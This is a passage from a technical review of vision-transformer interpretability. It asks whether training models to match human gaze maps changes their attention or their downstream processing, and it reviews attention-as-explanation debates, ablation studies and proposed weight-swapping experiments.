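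Researchers have to choose how to merge the heads. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest weight that any head gives to each patch. Christian and colleagues instead used one head for each task, choosing from the 32 in their transformer decoders the one that best matched human gaze. This choice inflated the scores by at most 0.003, according to their check on photographs they had not used to make it. A harmonized ViT could have a more human-like best head than an ordinary ViT even if both had the same rollout score.

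Further training can change a head's map considerably. Christian and colleagues first trained their models to describe scenes and then fine-tuned them for the social task. For one head in each transformer decoder, the maps of the same photograph before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of about 0.35. The models with LSTM decoders changed much less, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.77. These attention weights are in the text decoder and depend on the caption, so the numbers do not carry over to the class token of a ViT. But they are a reason to measure the change in attention for each photograph instead of inferring it from two averages.

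### Two meanings of "integrate"

Fel and colleagues use "integrate" in two senses. In their behavioural test, it refers to how fast an observer's accuracy rises as more of the important features become visible. Researchers can measure this from answers alone, in both people and networks. In the passage on rollout, they contrast integration with the allocation of attention, so the word must refer there to the parts of the network outside the attention weights, such as the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the classifier.

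A change in the first sense does not imply a change in the second. In a hypothetical model, the class token's attention weight on a dog's head is 0.25. The head's value for the "dog" score is proportional to how much of the head is visible, reaching 2 when all of it is. The model outputs "dog" when the weight times the value is at least 0.5.

| Model | Attention to the head | Value of the fully visible head | Share of the head the model needs to see |
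|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 2 | 100% |
| More attention | 0.50 | 2 | 50% |
| Larger value | 0.25 | 4 | 50% |

The second and third models have the same decision curve, so we cannot distinguish them by testing their answers, even though one allocates attention differently and the other uses the content differently.

The decision curve also depends on which regions are visible. Dallain and colleagues revealed photographs to a pretrained DINO classifier one region at a time. Regions selected using DINO's attention were more informative to the classifier than regions selected using models built to predict human gaze. The classifier was the same each time, so the difference came from the regions' locations. The behavioural test revealed only regions that people had marked, so a harmonized model could do better on it without changing the rule by which it combines evidence.

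The terms also shift between the main text and the appendix. The main text distinguishes *where* the important features are from *how* an observer uses them, with gradient maps as evidence of where and decision curves as evidence of how. The appendix's passage on rollout instead uses attention as evidence of where, and explains the new gradient maps by a change in decision-making. The two accounts are compatible if "where" means the regions that influence the answer in the main text and the regions that receive attention in the appendix. But then the large change in the gradient maps is a change in which regions influence the answer, and it is unclear whether this came about through attention, the content attention passes on, or both.

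Even the narrower meaning leaves a gap in the argument. Harmonization could have altered only how the attention weights change when the pixels change. The gradient maps would then differ and the rollouts would not, even though the attention mechanism itself had changed.

### What may have happened to attention

Attention very likely changed at least slightly. Retraining alone changed the rollout's rankings in the age-prediction transformers, and two separately trained ViTs would probably differ too, with or without harmonization. Fel and colleagues could more reasonably claim that harmonization changed attention no more than a second ordinary training run would have. Their result is compatible with this, but they report no second run to compare it with.

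The rollout scores are evidence against the idea that harmonization worked mainly by moving attention, in most heads and layers, towards the parts people mark. If it had, the rollout should have become more like the ClickMe maps. Its score had room to rise under either reading, but it did not. This makes changes elsewhere in the network a more likely explanation, provided that the comparison used enough photographs and a suitably trained ordinary model.

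Attention may also have changed in ways that rollout misses. A few heads could have started attending more to faces while others attended less, or attention could have become more sensitive to particular features. Fel and colleagues report no measurements of individual heads that could test this.

Finally, the two models' rollouts may differ substantially and still agree equally well with people. This could happen if the agreement comes from tendencies the models share, such as attending to the middle of the picture and to conspicuous objects, while the rest of each map varies from one training run to the next.

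## Can attention change while the decision stays the same?

The ViT in the harmonization experiment came to decide differently, while its rollout's agreement with people stayed almost the same. If attention and decisions can change separately, it should also be possible to train a model so that its attention changes but its decisions don't. Researchers debated this for language models in 2019. In 2026, Ethan Knights tried it on a vision transformer by training its rollout directly.

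### The dispute over language models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied text models simpler than transformers. In these models, a recurrent network processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map of the words responsible for the prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that, if the weights did identify those words, very different weights should give a different prediction.

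For each text, the researchers kept the word vectors fixed and searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals. In the classification tasks, the new weights were allowed to change the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01. The search often found weights that barely overlapped with the originals. For one negative film review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

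Jain and Wallace also compared the weights with gradients, using Kendall's rank correlation (the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders). The average correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 for the recurrent models. They were much higher, 0.50 to 0.79, for models in which each vector represented a single word, so mixing between words probably caused much of the disagreement. Jain and Wallace blocked the gradients' route through the attention weights, so the gradients covered only the route through the values.

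Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model could produce all the replacements. The average film review in the data has 179 words and the model outputs one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

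They therefore trained whole new models, which they called adversaries, with the loss

L = (difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

Both differences are relative to the original model, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the attention away from the original's. The table compares the adversaries with the original models and with models that had to weight all words equally. The scores are F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the adversary's attention and the original's, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap.

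| Task | Original | Equal weights | Adversary | Attention divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

A single trained model can therefore make nearly the same predictions as the original with quite different attention, but only if training deliberately pushes the attention to differ. Models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained only to copy the original predictions had attention divergences of just 0.04 to 0.10. On two further tasks, classifying news articles and newsgroup posts, equal attention weights did almost as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

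They also tested whether the weights identify useful words. They applied each model's weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversary's weights. This adversary was more extreme, with a divergence of 0.615, but it still scored 0.905 with its own recurrent network. That network had presumably moved information about the review into the vectors of otherwise uninformative words. On the anaemia task, the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones.

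Each side is partly right. Ordinary training does not produce arbitrary attention weights, and Jain and Wallace's search exaggerated how freely a real model's attention can vary. They acknowledged that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's own adversarial models confirm that the same predictions can come with different attention, and they urge caution in looking for a single faithful explanation in a model's attention weights. They still consider attention usable as a plausible rationale, which is a weaker standard than faithfulness. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) later reviewed the debate and found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

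### How much freedom a vision transformer has

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that a transformer's attention weights can change without affecting its output. For example, if the value vectors of three tokens are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1. Such alternative weights exist whenever there are sufficiently more tokens than entries in a value vector, unless the original weights are too close to zero to change.

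In ViT-B/16, each token has 197 attention weights per head, and a value vector has 64 entries. Keeping the head's output for that token fixed imposes at most 64 conditions on the weights, and requiring them to add up to 1 imposes one more. That leaves at least 132 independent directions in which the weights could change.

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak in attention to the separator token in the middle layers. Effective attention can contain negative weights, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection whose result is still a probability distribution.

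The proof does not show that a model could produce the alternative attention weights, which have to come from its queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) makes this point and argues that the dimension of the key vectors also matters. In ViT-B/16, if the keys and values stay the same, a token can change its attention weights in a head only through the 64 entries of its query. Keeping the output fixed imposes about as many conditions, so normally no small change in the attention weights is possible without changing the output. Training can also alter the keys and values, so a retrained model has many more ways to change its attention weights while keeping the same output.

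### Training the rollout to match people

In April 2026, Knights reported in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* that he had fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16 on 10,000 photographs from SALICON, the collection in which people used a mouse to mark where they looked. His loss had two parts:

L = L_distill + λ L_KL

L_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's rollout and the human map, a measure of how far one distribution is from the other. L_distill is the mean squared difference between the class token after the last layer and the original model's class token for the same photograph. Knights set λ to 1 without trying other values. He updated only the self-attention parameters, about a third of the model, and froze the feed-forward networks, the normalisation and the classifier. As a control, he fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the same human maps, shuffled so that each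 photograph had another photograph's map.

On 5,000 other SALICON photographs, the fine-tuned model's rollout agreed with the human maps better than the original's or the control's on all five measures. Its correlation with the human map rose for every photograph. The control had learned from the same set of maps, including any general preference for the centre, so the fine-tuned model's lead over it must come from what the maps showed about particular photographs.

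Knights then tested for three tendencies of human viewers. He measured how much attention falls on each kind of object relative to its area, and how spread out the map is:

| Measure | People | Original | Shuffled control | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people and animals over inanimate objects | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Preference for small objects over large ones | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
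| Entropy in bits (lower is more concentrated) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

The original model preferred large objects and fine-tuning reversed this, but both preferences were very small, with standardized effect sizes of −0.06 and 0.07 (0.2 conventionally counts as small). The control accounts for about two fifths of the shift. Entropy moved only a tenth of the way to the human value.

A partial move towards the human maps would be enough to explain the reversal. A blend of 57% of the original model's map and 43% of the human map would have a preference of about 0.009, the same as the fine-tuned model's. Knights argues that the reversal is hard to explain as absorption of the human maps and suggests a genuine change in the model's representations. But the training rewarded a closer match to maps in which small objects receive more attention, so the reversal is not independent evidence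 of a deeper change.

### Accuracy after the change

Classification accuracy was statistically equivalent before and after fine-tuning. Knights measured accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, on 5,000 of them with 15 kinds of severe distortion (ImageNet-C), and on about 18,500 pictures of objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet). The Bayes factors in favour of no difference were 222, 243 and 89, respectively. A factor of 222 means the results were 222 times more probable if the average accuracies were equal than if they differed, given an assumption about how large a difference might be. When there is no difference, Bayes factors grow with the number of images, which may partly explain the lower value for ObjectNet.

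The same idea failed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights concludes that a vision transformer has a separable attention mechanism that a convolutional network lacks.

The comparison between ResNet-50 and the ViT is too uneven to support this conclusion. ResNet-50 has no attention weights, so Knights trained its Grad-CAM maps instead. He updated the entire last block, including the layers that compute features, whereas in the ViT he had frozen the feed-forward networks in every block. He also gave the human maps a weight of 0.01 instead of 1 and halved the learning rate. The Grad-CAM maps moved away from their training target, so the training may have failed to optimize its objective.

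Other researchers have trained Grad-CAM maps successfully in convolutional networks. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewarded maps for being bright inside an object's outline and dark outside it. On photographs of pets, the maps' overlap with the outlines reached 67% for a ResNet-18 and 80% for a ViT-B/16. Accuracy was comparable or better across the classification experiments. *CAMAL* used outlines rather than gaze as targets, but its results show that a convolutional network's maps can change substantially without the damage Knights observed.

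### Is this the reverse of harmonization?

On the surface, the two experiments form a neat pair:

| | Harmonization | Knights's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Map trained to match people | Gradient map | Attention rollout |
| Human maps | Features marked as useful (ClickMe) | Places viewed (SALICON) |
| Constraint on the output | Correct class | Class token close to the original |
| Rollout's agreement with people | Almost unchanged | Higher |
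| Gradient map's agreement with people | Much higher | Not reported |
| Accuracy | Higher | Equivalent |

The most important difference is that Knights's loss keeps the model's output close to the original. The frozen classifier reads only the class token, so a model that reproduced the original class token exactly would give the same class scores. Knights therefore trained for stable decisions as well as new attention, whereas Fel and colleagues trained for correct answers and did not hold the model to its earlier outputs. Like Knights's loss, Wiegreffe and Pinter's keeps the output close to an original model's while changing the attention. These two experiments show that a model can be trained to do both, but they do not show that its decisions would stay the same if attention changed without the constraint.

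The constraint does not make the result trivial, because it applied only to SALICON photographs and accuracy also held on three other sets of images. But Knights measured the change in attention on SALICON and accuracy on the other sets, so we don't know how much attention changed on the images the model classified. The small shifts in entropy and object preference suggest a modest change, which might leave accuracy intact even if the classifier depended heavily on attention.

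The trainable parameters also included more than the ones that set the attention weights. Knights does not list the trainable matrices, but the query, key, value and output projections of ViT-B/16 together make up 32.7% of its parameters, which is the share he reports. Queries and keys alone would be about 16%. The model could therefore have changed its values to compensate for the new attention weights. Suppose the class token's weight on a patch showing a dog's head doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, while the patch's value for the "dog" score halves from 2 to 1. The patch looks brighter in the rollout, but it contributes 0.5 to the score both times.

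Changes to these projections can have large effects. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), Knights fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, on new classification tasks. Keeping only the changes to the value and output projections was enough to correct at least 25% to 81% of the original model's errors, depending on the task. Knights describes his procedure as separating attention from encoded knowledge because he froze the feed-forward networks. The separation is incomplete, since the value and output projections also determine what content reaches the class token. Training only the query and key projections would have been a cleaner test.

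Models with equivalent accuracy can also make different decisions. Two models that are each right on 80% of images can disagree on up to 40% of them, if they make their mistakes on different images. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives an example where classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases. Knights's Bayesian test compares average accuracy, so an image the new model newly gets right can cancel out one it newly gets wrong.

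Such disagreement occurs even after much milder changes than fine-tuning. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested image classifiers, including a vision transformer, after conversion to 8-bit numbers for use on small devices. In the versions that kept their accuracy, 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions still changed. The constraint on the class token probably kept disagreement low in Knights's model, but he does not report how often its predicted class matched the original model's.

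The largest gap in the parallel with harmonization is the lack of gradient maps. In a true reverse of harmonization, the rollout would change and the gradient maps would not. Knights's constraint does not keep the gradient maps fixed, because Anders and colleagues proved that two models can agree on every realistic image and still have different gradients. Fine-tuning may even have made the gradient maps more human-like, in which case the two interventions would partly overlap. Knights also did not repeat the test in which people and models classify partly hidden objects, so his model could give the same answers on whole photographs while needing different parts of them.

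### What the two experiments establish together

A rollout's agreement with people and a model's classification performance can change separately. Harmonization changed decisions with almost no change in the rollout's score, and Knights improved the score with no measurable change in accuracy. A more human-like rollout is therefore not evidence that a model classifies better or makes more human-like decisions, nor does a stable score show that its decisions are stable.

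A single model's attention can also look the same when its outcomes differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model told not to use a particular word. Among the prompts where the model was most inclined to use the word, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. These weights are averages over heads, so individual heads could still have behaved differently.

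None of these results shows that attention and decision-making are independent parts of a network. Showing this would require changing the attention weights while holding the values and everything after them fixed, and finding that the decisions stay the same. Jain and Wallace came closest, but in much simpler models and with weights chosen separately for each text. Harmonization did not hold those other parts of the network fixed, and Knights trained the values together with the attention weights.

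## Which experiments can locate a change inside the model?

Researchers can use interventions to narrow down which part of a vision transformer changed. They alter one part of the model, leave the rest as it is, and measure the effect on the output. In the harmonized ViT, the change could lie in the attention weights, the values, the feed-forward layers, the classifier, or several of these. A correlation with a human map cannot distinguish these possibilities, because different changes can produce the same correlation.

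In the earlier example of a dog's head, one model doubled its attention weight from 0.25 to 0.5 and another doubled the value, but their decision curves were the same. Setting the weight to 0.25 in both models would distinguish them, because it would halve the first model's output and leave the second's unchanged.

Two common interventions are ablation, which replaces the output of one part of the model with zero or with its average over many images, and activation patching, which copies an internal result from a run on one image into a run on another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used patching on a vision transformer that counts objects. One image contained objects A and B, and a second contained only A. Copying the middle-layer tokens at A from the one-object run into the two-object run changed the answer from 2 to 1, although A looked the same in both images. The tokens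 at A evidently carried information about the total count, which a heat map highlighting A would not reveal.

### What attention and feed-forward layers contribute

Residual connections make the class token's final vector a sum of its starting vector and everything that the attention steps and feed-forward networks added to it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the attention part further, by head and by patch. The contribution of patch i through head h in layer l is

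c = P α W z

where α is the class token's attention weight on the patch, z is the patch's token, W combines the head's value and output projections, and P maps the result to the model's final image vector. CLIP classifies a photograph by finding the class description whose text vector is most similar to this image vector, so each contribution counts for or against a class.

Gandelsman and colleagues then replaced the contributions of all feed-forward networks with their averages over ImageNet. Accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, and from 75.3% to 74.1% in the larger ViT-L/14. Replacing the attention contributions of every layer except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy fell drastically when they replaced those of the last four too.

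These are only direct effects. A feed-forward network in layer 5 can change a patch token, and attention in layer 11 can carry the result to the class token. The decomposition attributes the whole effect to attention in layer 11. *Pruning by Block Benefit* (2025) measured how much each kind of layer helps tokens distinguish between classes. Feed-forward layers barely improved the class token, but they improved the patch tokens more than attention layers did.

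Early attention also matters more than its direct effect suggests. *First Attentions Last* (2025) removed attention from one layer of a ViT-B at a time. Removing it from the first layer reduced accuracy far more than removing it from any other layer except the last. If the first layer's direct effect is as small in this model as in CLIP, most of its influence must come through later layers.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the classifier, which normally reads only the class token, to every patch token. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, the correct class scored highest of the 1,000 classes for 60.7% of patch tokens. When they blocked attention between patches, this fell to 0.12%, close to chance. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token made no difference. Patch tokens therefore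 need information from one another to represent the class, though such a drastic intervention cannot show which exchanges matter.

Background patches also carried information about the class. The correct class scored highest for 56.2% of them, and for 38.7% even after Vilas and colleagues removed every patch of the object from the input. Some of this information therefore came from surroundings typical of the class. A bright background patch on a rollout map may mark real evidence that people would have overlooked.

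Attention layers made weaker changes towards the correct class than feed-forward layers did, but in more tokens and earlier in the network. The feed-forward changes occurred mostly around the second-to-last layer, which makes sense because changes the last feed-forward network makes to the patches cannot reach the class token.

*Beyond Head Importance* (2026) removed individual heads from video transformers and measured how much each removal changed the tokens, both before and after the next feed-forward network. The change after that network was one of the main predictors of the head's importance. Retraining the feed-forward layers could therefore change how much a head matters without changing where it attends.

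Together, these studies make Fel and colleagues' interpretation plausible. Harmonization could have changed what the feed-forward layers add to the patch tokens, while attention moved the new content between tokens in much the same pattern as before. But a change in attention between patches could also have greatly affected the class scores.

### Removing heads

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled each head in the last four layers of a CLIP model with the text descriptions that best accounted for variation in its output. Some heads specialised in colour, shape, number or location. The researchers then tested the location heads on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land because they rely on the background.

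Replacing the location heads' direct contributions with averages raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9% in ViT-L/14. In ViT-H/14, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%. A few heads can strongly influence which evidence a model uses, and rollout would average them with all the others. This kind of ablation replaces a head's whole direct contribution, so it does not separate the effect of the head's attention weights from the effect of its values.

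Removing ten random heads from ViT-L/14 also raised the worst-group accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five trials. Without this control, removing the location heads would seem to explain more of the improvement. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends such controls, along with separate data for choosing and testing the heads. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, five heads affected a copying task more than the controls did, but it was uncertain whether those effects were specific to the task.

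### Tracing features and connections

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces visual features instead of attention heads. It uses sparse autoencoders, which express each token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. People could interpret many of these features, such as "green" or "round fruit". The method estimates how strongly features in one layer influence those in the next and keeps the most influential features as a circuit.

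To test a circuit, the researchers kept its features and set all others to their median values. In an ordinary ViT, the circuits preserved an average of 94.1% of the class score across circuit sizes, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. The circuits preserved 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP.

One circuit showed that the ViT used graffiti to recognise freight cars. In seven classes with known shortcuts like this, the researchers removed the feature responsible. The model became better at telling images of the real object from images that contained only the shortcut (the area under the curve rose from 0.854 to 0.904). Overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

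On a harmonized ViT, the method could show whether features for animal faces had gained influence and background features had lost it. It could not show whether attention or the feed-forward layers caused the change, because it links features from layer to layer without modelling the two separately.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) did include these parts. The researchers compared each photograph with a copy in which software had erased the object and filled in the background. They tested the connections between heads and feed-forward networks one at a time, replacing the information each carried with the information from the copy and discarding the connection if the class score hardly changed. The remaining circuits were up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. The researchers gave each attention layer a single shared input to keep the search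 manageable. Changing a connection to that input alters the queries, keys and values together, so finding the cause of harmonization's effects would require separate interventions on each.

Comparing which features are active in two models would not be enough either. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that the most active features in the late layers of a ViT-B often did not drive the classification and could even work against it.

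In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) recorded a video transformer's attention and feed-forward outputs on a video of a bowling strike and patched them into the model's processing of a gutter-ball video. He concluded that attention collects evidence and feed-forward layers combine it into the concept of success. The experiment used only this pair of videos, and the model classified both as "bowling", so it is weak evidence about how either kind of layer contributes to a class decision.

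### Training a model around another model's attention

Researchers have also transferred attention from one vision transformer to another. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, used a teacher that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. For every image, the teacher computed its attention weights and a student used them in place of its own. The student started from random parameters and learned everything else. The results on ImageNet for ViT-L were:

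| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch, with its own attention | 83.0% |
| With attention from an untrained teacher | 72.7% |
| With attention from the pretrained teacher | 85.1% |
| Fine-tuning the whole pretrained teacher | 85.7% |

Copying only the attention weights gave the student most of the benefit of pretraining. But the student's internal representations differed from the fine-tuned teacher's about as much as those of a model trained from scratch did. Two models can therefore have identical attention weights and still process the content differently. Fel and colleagues believe this happened in harmonization, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

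*Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 model families. Transfer helped with seven families, but with the other four the student did up to 5.1 percentage points worse than one trained from scratch. The teachers in those four families had components that the student lacked, such as learned factors that scale what each layer adds. Adding the same components to the student, with random starting values, made transfer help for all four.

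In another test, Qin and colleagues initialised either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers from a teacher and then trained the whole student:

| Teacher | Neither | Attention only | Feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 66.0% | 71.7% | 77.7% |
| DINOv2-S | 65.3% | 63.7% | 69.2% |
| CLIP-B | 70.3% | 69.4% | 74.7% |

The feed-forward layers were the more useful starting point every time. This is consistent with the earlier result, since these students could change their attention during training, but it makes it hard to argue that attention holds most of what a vision transformer has learned.

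### Comparing the harmonized model's heads

Fel and colleagues do not report comparing attention matrices directly or intervening on them. The three tests below are proposals. Each needs an ordinary ViT trained with the same recipe as the harmonized one, and photographs that neither model saw in training.

The simplest test is to run both models on the same photographs and compare their attention matrices head by head. The comparison should include the rows of the patch tokens as well as the class token, since patches build class information by exchanging information with each other. Heads have no natural order, so head 3 in one model may correspond to head 7 in the other. One can match them by computing the similarity of all 144 cross-model pairs of heads in a layer and choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, then measure the remaining differences on other photographs.

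Two ordinary ViTs trained from different random starting points would provide the baseline. If attention differs no more between the harmonized and ordinary models than between those two, that would support the claim that harmonization left attention largely unchanged. A consistently larger difference, especially in heads that influence the class score, would count against that claim. But it would not prove that attention caused the new decisions, because changes in an earlier feed-forward layer can alter the attention weights in later layers.

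For matched heads, one can also split the change in a patch's direct contribution. If a is the ordinary model's attention weight and s the amount the patch's value adds to the class score at full weight, and Δ marks the change in the harmonized model, then

Δ(as) = s Δa + a Δs + Δa Δs

Suppose the weight rises from 0.25 to 0.30 and the value from 2 to 4. The contribution rises by 0.7, of which 0.1 comes from the weight alone, 0.5 from the value alone, and 0.1 from both changing together. A dominant value term across many photographs would support Fel and colleagues' claim, and a dominant weight term would be evidence against it. But the value term includes the effects of attention in earlier layers, so this calculation cannot establish whether the claim is true.

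### Swapping the attention weights

A stronger test would run one model with the other's attention weights. For each photograph, the donor model computes its weights, and the recipient uses them with its own values, feed-forward layers and classifier. Measuring the gradient maps of both hybrids would give clear predictions. The first and last rows are the alignment scores that Fel and colleagues reported, and the others are hypothetical:

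| Attention weights | Rest of the model | If the change lies outside attention | If it lies in the attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Harmonized | Ordinary | near 29% | near 73% |
| Ordinary | Harmonized | near 73% | near 29% |
| Harmonized | Harmonized | 72.6% | 72.6% |

The derivative must run through both the donor and the recipient, or the calculation will treat the imported attention weights as constants and omit their response to the pixels. The test should also measure decision curves on partly hidden objects. Fel and colleagues' interpretation predicts that a hybrid with ordinary attention and harmonized processing would need no more of the object than the fully harmonized model does. If the more human-like curve came with the harmonized attention weights instead, the interpretation would be wrong.

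The result could also be intermediate or uninterpretable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a transplanted result may not fit its new context, and that redundant circuits can hide an effect. A recipient trained only with its own attention may fail simply because the imported weights produce token states that did not occur in its training. Unlike Li and colleagues' student, which could learn to use its teacher's weights, the recipient has no chance to adapt.

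Swapping attention weights between two ordinary ViTs, again after matching their heads, would serve as a control. If accuracy collapsed there too, a collapse in the harmonized hybrids could not be attributed to harmonization. A less disruptive experiment would mix the two sets of weights, starting with 10% from the donor and gradually increasing its share. Each row would still add up to 1, and the recipient's internal states would stay closer to those it normally produces.

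Swapping the values would be harder because two separately trained models may not share an internal coordinate system. If one stores evidence of fur in entry 10 of its vectors and the other in entry 300, values copied from one model would put that evidence in the wrong entry for the other. Attention weights avoid this problem because they are indexed by patch, and patch 57 covers the same place in both models.

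One could avoid both difficulties by training two copies of the same ordinary ViT further, one with the harmonization loss and one without. Their heads and coordinates would start out identical and probably stay similar enough to swap individual parts between them, including the feed-forward layers and the classifier. This would test harmonization as fine-tuning, which might change a model differently from harmonization throughout training.

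### Gradient maps with attention held constant

The gradient reaches the pixels through both the values and the attention weights. A third test would separate these routes by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. Wróbel and colleagues already do this for attention, normalisation and activation functions together. This test should hold only the attention weights constant, so that any difference from the full gradient comes from how those weights depend on the pixels.

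If harmonization made the new maps agree much better with the ClickMe maps, with roughly the same gain as for the full gradient maps, this would support a change in how the model processes the content it attends to. If the new maps barely improved, the gain in the full maps would depend on the attention route. Harmonization would then have made the model's attention more responsive to the features people mark, even if the attention weights on the original photograph were the same, and the claim that it left attention alone would be wrong.

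The constant weights still determine how much of each value passes through, so a difference in the weights could also improve these maps. One could check for this by computing the harmonized model's map with the ordinary model's constant weights, though this has the same risks as any swap.

### Repeating the training

All three tests need several training runs, because two models can differ by chance. One could train five harmonized and five ordinary ViTs with the same recipe and different random seeds, which gives 25 mixed pairs and 20 pairs of the same kind. If rollout scores and matched heads differ about as much in same-kind pairs as in mixed pairs, the result supports Fel and colleagues' claim that attention was unaffected. Clearly larger differences in the mixed pairs would refute it.

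The 45 pairs are not independent, since each model appears in nine of them. A fair test would therefore shuffle the labels "harmonized" and "ordinary" among the ten models. There are 252 ways to choose which five count as harmonized, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.004. With three models of each kind there are only 20 ways, so the smallest possible p-value would be 0.05.

To support the original interpretation, the researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, then show that the uncertainty interval around their estimate lies within that limit. A non-significant difference would not be enough, because a small or noisy experiment could easily miss a real change. Harmonizing one model took about a day on eight TPU cores, so many laboratories could harmonize ten.
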